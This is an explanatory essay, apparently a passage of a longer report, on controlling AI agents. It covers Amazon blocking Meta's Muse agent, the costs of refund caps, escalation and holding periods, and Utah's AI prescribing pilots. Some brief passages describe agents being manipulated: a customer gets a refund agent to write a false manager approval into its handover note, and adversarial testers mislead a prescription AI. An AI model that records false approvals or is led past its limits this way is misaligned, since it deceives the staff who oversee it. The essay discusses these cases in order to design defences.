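On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without reading them. Both statements could be true, because keeping a password from the model, as the credential proxies described earlier do, still leaves it with the company that runs the storage.

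Muse also differs from Comet in where it runs. According to TechSpot, it runs in a virtual machine on Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers may be the ones contacting Amazon. The August ruling may not help Meta, because it protected a company whose servers did not contact Amazon.

Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage developers to build agents that run through users' own browsers and devices. This could work against sandboxing, because a disposable cloud machine keeps an agent away from the user's files, while an agent in the user's everyday browser may have access to every logged-in account. Developers who move an agent onto the user's device for legal reasons will need to add limits there.

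### Depending on a platform

A platform can change its terms after developers have built an agent around it. eBay, for example, now prohibits buying agents that it has not approved, according to Briefly's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents*. The platform can also cut off access from one day to the next, as Muse's users discovered. Suppose an agent completes 95% of a household's shopping tasks, and a fifth of the tasks involve one shop. If that shop blocks the agent, its success rate falls to

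0.8 × 95% = 76%,

although the model is as good as it was the day before.

The platform may also prefer its own agent. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, and its experimental agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app. Those retailers should be free to refuse Buy for Me under the principle that Amazon applies to Muse. Amazon's own agent is in no danger of losing access to Amazon, so it could become the most dependable one there even if a rival has a better model. Customers would then have no neutral agent to check its recommendations against.

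Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some retailers accept shopping agents while others, including Amazon, block them. A small shop that pays for advertising may welcome an agent that arrives ready to buy.

The risk of losing access is rarely a reason to avoid connectors altogether. The hypothetical connector described earlier cost $6,000 to build and saved $1,200 a month after maintenance. If the platform withdraws access with probability *q* each month, the connector lasts 1/*q* months on average. It is worth building if

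$1,200 / *q* > $6,000, or *q* < 20%.

Most platforms are more stable than that. A company whose whole product depends on one platform has far more to lose than $6,000, so it should negotiate a notice period before it builds anything. Switching to a GUI agent when a platform withdraws its API is a poor backup plan, because the platform can block that agent too.

Users face a related choice between an agent that is dependable in a few applications and one that is less predictable in many. Suppose a completed task is worth $5. A narrow agent can attempt 40% of a user's tasks and succeeds at 98% of those, while a broad agent can attempt 95% and succeeds at 85% of those. The table gives each agent's average value per task, across all the user's tasks.

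| Cost of a failed task | Narrow agent | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.88 | $2.61 |
| $50 | $1.56 | −$3.09 |

The two are equally good when a failure costs about $15. The broad agent is better for finding a kettle, where the user can ignore a bad suggestion, but not for ordering a $300 one that the shop won't take back.

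## How do the three methods combine, and which suits which task?

A shop with a refund agent can limit how much the agent may pay, have it pass doubtful requests to staff, and hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel a mistake. Each precaution can save money on its own, but they prevent some of the same losses, so using all three is not always cheapest.

### A refund agent in numbers

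Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month. All the figures in this example are invented. With general access to the shop's systems and nobody checking its work, the agent gets 3% of requests wrong, at an average cost of $200 per mistake. The expected loss is

10,000 × 0.03 × $200 = $60,000.

The shop then replaces the agent's general access with a single refund tool that has a fixed limit. The 15% of requests above the limit go to staff at $4 each, or $6,000 in total. The agent decides the other 8,500 and, with fewer choices, gets only 2% wrong. The limit keeps the average loss to $30, so these 170 mistakes cost $5,100. The total cost is $11,100.

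Next, the agent escalates the 5% of its requests that it is least sure about. Staff handle these 425 requests for $1,700. If they correct half of the 170 mistakes, the other half cost $2,550, and the total falls to $10,250. Finally, the shop adds the one-day holding period. If that recovers 60% of the remaining loss, the total falls to $8,720.

| Arrangement | Staff time | Mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
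| General access, no checks | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Capped tool | $6,000 | $5,100 | $11,100 |
| Capped tool, escalation | $7,700 | $2,550 | $10,250 |
| Capped tool, escalation, holding period | $7,700 | $1,020 | $8,720 |
| Capped tool, holding period | $6,000 | $2,040 | $8,040 |
| Capped tool, escalation at random | $7,700 | $4,845 | $12,545 |

The cheapest arrangement has no escalation, because the holding period cuts the average cost of a mistake from $30 to $12. Under the escalation rule, a $4 review is then worthwhile only if the request has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The escalated requests are wrong 20% of the time, which justifies a review at $30 per mistake but not at $12. The shop could still escalate the few requests that are much more likely to be wrong than the rest.

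Escalating 5% of requests at random catches only 5% of the mistakes and costs $1,445 more than not escalating. Without a holding period, escalation breaks even only if the escalated 5% contains at least a third of all the mistakes. A shop can check this by having staff review a random sample of the requests the agent did not escalate.

These results depend on the size of the losses. If the limit reduced the average loss only to $100, escalation would save $6,800 without a holding period and $1,700 with one. The table also doesn't count the inconvenience to customers of waiting longer for their money during the holding period. Without escalation, the holding period saves $3,060, or 36 cents per refund, so it isn't worthwhile if the delay does more than 36 cents' worth of harm per refund.

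The table also assumes that staff never make mistakes. If they get 1% of the 1,500 large requests wrong, at $200 each, their mistakes cost $3,000, about as much as the holding period saves. Mistakes on large refunds probably cost more than $200, so the shop may gain more from helping staff decide those cases correctly than from refining the agent's escalation rule.

### How the methods interfere

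One precaution can also make another less effective. A sandbox, for example, can hide what a human helper needs to see. Suppose an agent is repairing a fault in a shop's order system, using a disposable copy of the database with invented customers. The fault comes from one real customer's malformed address. A person who joins the session when the agent gets stuck sees the same invented customers and cannot find the cause either. A credential proxy creates a similar problem, because a helper who sees only a placeholder cannot tell whether the real password has expired.

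The helper therefore needs a separate, read-only view of the live records, which the agent cannot use. The system should also save the sandbox's files and logs when the agent asks for help, because deleting the sandbox at the end of the run would otherwise destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

Human help can also provide a way around the agent's limits, because an employee usually has more access than the agent. If a customer persuades the agent to write in its handover note that a manager has approved a $900 refund, the employee may pay it, even though the agent's own tool would have refused. Limiting how much the employee can pay, and counting only the manager's own record as approval, would prevent this.

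Narrow permissions can overload the people who review exceptions. In Noyan's evaluation of task-based limits, a fifth of tasks lacked a permission they needed. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would produce about 2,000 extra requests, and tired reviewers can become less careful with the serious ones. Developers can reduce these requests by automatically refusing actions that a job never requires.

Rollback can erase a human helper's work. If an employee corrects a delivery address and the system later rolls back to a snapshot taken before the correction, the wrong address comes back. The system can prevent this by taking a new snapshot whenever a person hands control back to the agent.

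Finally, two checks may miss the same errors, as two remote assistants might if they looked at the same bad camera image. Checks that use different evidence are more likely to fail independently. For instance, a program that compares a refund with the bank's record of the payment adds more than a second reader of the customer's message.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing an AI service that combines narrow actions with human review. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Patients upload photos of their faces and answer questions about their health. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

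Utah runs the pilot under what it calls a regulatory sandbox, a legal rather than a computing arrangement in which the state relaxes particular rules for one product for a limited time. The state's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to exclude liability for harm in its terms of service and states that the relief is not an endorsement. The relief covers only state rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

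Most of the protection comes from limiting what the AI can do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists creams and gels the AI may prescribe, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI may not prescribe oral medicines. "Hard stops" make it refuse or escalate cases in which the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, among others. Patients can also ask for a free consultation with a doctor at any time.

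Doctors check the prescriptions in three stages, with less oversight at each stage. The news reports and the state's own description differ on the details:

| Stage | News reports | State's description |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent doctors approve every prescription |
| Review after issue | Doctors review prescriptions daily, for about 500 patients | Doctors review prescriptions weekly |
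| Sampling | Doctors review a sample every week | Doctors review at least 10% every month, plus any reported harm or disagreement |

The two versions also differ on what ends the first stage. In the news reports, it ends after a set number of patients. The state instead requires doctors to agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". The state's version is safer because a bad result prevents the company from moving on. It also requires Nolla to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to approving every prescription.

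Nolla has a commercial reason to want the later stages, because at $4.99 a month it probably could not pay two doctors to approve every prescription for long. Someone other than the company should therefore decide when it has met the conditions. In Utah, the state has to approve the first change.

### What 100 clean cases can show

Suppose doctors check the first 100 prescriptions and find nothing wrong. If the AI makes errors at a rate *p*, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of 100 clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

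*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

The clean run therefore rules out error rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, *n* clean cases rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*, which is 0.6% for 500 cases. To rule out more than one error in 10,000, doctors would need about 30,000 clean cases.

This limit assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, the true rate could be about 6%. A second doctor helps less than one might expect, because both see the same photographs and answers. If a patient forgets to mention a medicine, neither doctor can tell from the file.

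Doctors will probably disagree with some of the AI's recommendations in the first 100 cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. At that rate, doctors could disagree with up to four of the first 100. If Utah applied its 95% threshold to only 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass 79% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would pass 18% of the time. This is a good reason for the state to insist on hundreds of cases.

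Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety. Two doctors may reasonably prefer different creams, but one prescription for a pregnant patient could matter more than 20 such disagreements. Utah's separate condition that no hard stops be missed addresses part of this problem, but the first stage may include no patients with an unusual risk. If a fault affects one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that it will affect none of the first 100.

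The first stage is good at finding common errors, and it finds them before the patient receives anything. Later reviews can measure how often errors occur, but the patient may already be using the treatment. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of them wrong, and doctors review a random 10%. The chance that their sample contains at least one of the five is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

They have a 35% chance of finding none in two months. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients, reported in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, may reveal some errors sooner, such as a cream that irritates the skin. The check-ins are less likely to reveal a condition that the AI mistook for acne if it causes no new symptoms.

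### Lessons from the refill pilot

An older Utah pilot shows how such a schedule can change. An AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out the original schedule. It required a doctor's approval for the first 250 patients and a later review for the next 1,000. After that, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

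The list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, from vitamins to blood thinners, so a total of 250 cases could include very few of the riskier drugs. If ten groups of drugs had 25 cases each, a clean record in one group would rule out only error rates above about 11%. Utah has since changed the rule to require 250 filled prescriptions in each group before that group can advance. A clean record in a group would then rule out error rates above about 1.2%. The state also removed a headache medicine and a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list.

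In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the AI escalated the other 28%. The 91% agreement rate is below the 95% that Utah's stages for newer pilots require, although the sample was small and a disagreement is not necessarily a dangerous error. Doctronic's own doctors judged the recommendations, and the state has begun an independent review.

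Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to stop. According to News From The States, the state declined because a doctor was still approving every renewal. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to mislead the system had found possible weaknesses. Ordinary cases would probably not expose these, since most patients have no reason to deceive the AI. A schedule based on counting ordinary cases therefore needs separate tests by people trying to break the system.

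The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. This condition is reasonable because a company's own doctors may judge its product generously. It can still allow gradual change, since the cases that doctors approve in the first stage can supply the evidence if outsiders examine them.

A business could loosen its oversight of a refund agent in the same way. Having employees check the first 1,000 requests under the limit would cost $4,000 and reveal about 20 mistakes at the 2% error rate. The business would learn which types of request go wrong and whether the agent's uncertainty predicts those mistakes. Since a wrong refund costs only $30 on average, it could then move quickly to checking random samples. It should repeat the full check after replacing the model, because the earlier results came from the old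 one.

### Matching methods to tasks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is more cautious about testing medical uses when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. Outside medicine, the choice of method also depends on how easily someone can check the work, how much time they have, and how many actions need checking. The table applies these considerations to four common uses of agents.

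| Task | Can mistakes be undone? | How easy is checking? | Time to check | Volume | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Usually, inside a copy of the project | Tests catch many errors | Minutes or hours | Many small commands | Sandboxing |
| Customer service | Payments partly, disclosures never | Easy for fixed rules, hard for disputed facts | Seconds in a chat, longer for a payment | Many similar requests | Scoped integration |
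| Web purchases | Often until the order ships | Easy for the buyer | Usually minutes | A few per user | Human fallback |
| Physical robots | Not after an injury | Hard when the sensors are confused | Less than a second before a collision, longer once stopped | Continuous movement | Human fallback, once the robot has stopped safely |

**Coding** suits sandboxing because most of the work happens in files that a snapshot can restore. An agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, far more than a person can judge carefully. In a sandbox, it can fail without doing much harm. Automatic tests can then check the result, and a person can review the finished change once. Sandboxing becomes less adequate when the agent obtains a credential for a live system, as it did at PocketOS.

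In **customer service**, thousands of people ask for the same few things, so the cost of building a connector is spread over many requests. A program can enforce a refund limit or check that the customer owns the order, and it does so equally well on every request. Employees can then concentrate on disputes, where the facts are unclear. The main gap is that the agent can still write a message promising a larger refund than the tool allows, so the shop should let it confirm a refund only after the tool has accepted it.

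**Web purchases** depend more on the user. Many shops offer no connector or block outside agents, and a sandbox cannot tell whether the agent has chosen the right kettle. The buyer can check the product, price and delivery address in a few seconds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a $300 purchase is wrong, the shop won't take it back, and the buyer notices four mistakes in five. Asking for confirmation then saves

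0.05 × 0.8 × $300 = $12

on average, in return for perhaps ten seconds of attention. People buy few enough things that they may actually read the request. A payment card with a low spending limit adds a cheap second protection for times when they don't.

**Physical robots** have to avoid collisions by themselves, so people are most useful after the robot has stopped. How long it can wait for help depends on where it is, perhaps an hour for a warehouse arm inside a fence but only minutes for a robotaxi in a traffic lane. Limits on speed and operating area partly serve as a sandbox by reducing the harm a robot can cause and keeping it away from places where help would arrive too late.

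Many jobs combine actions with different risks, so a developer should choose precautions for each action rather than for the agent as a whole. A coding agent can edit and test a copy of a website in a sandbox without supervision. To publish the new version, it can use a tool that does only that and keeps the old version available. If the update would also delete customer records, the tool should wait for a person to check which records it will delete.
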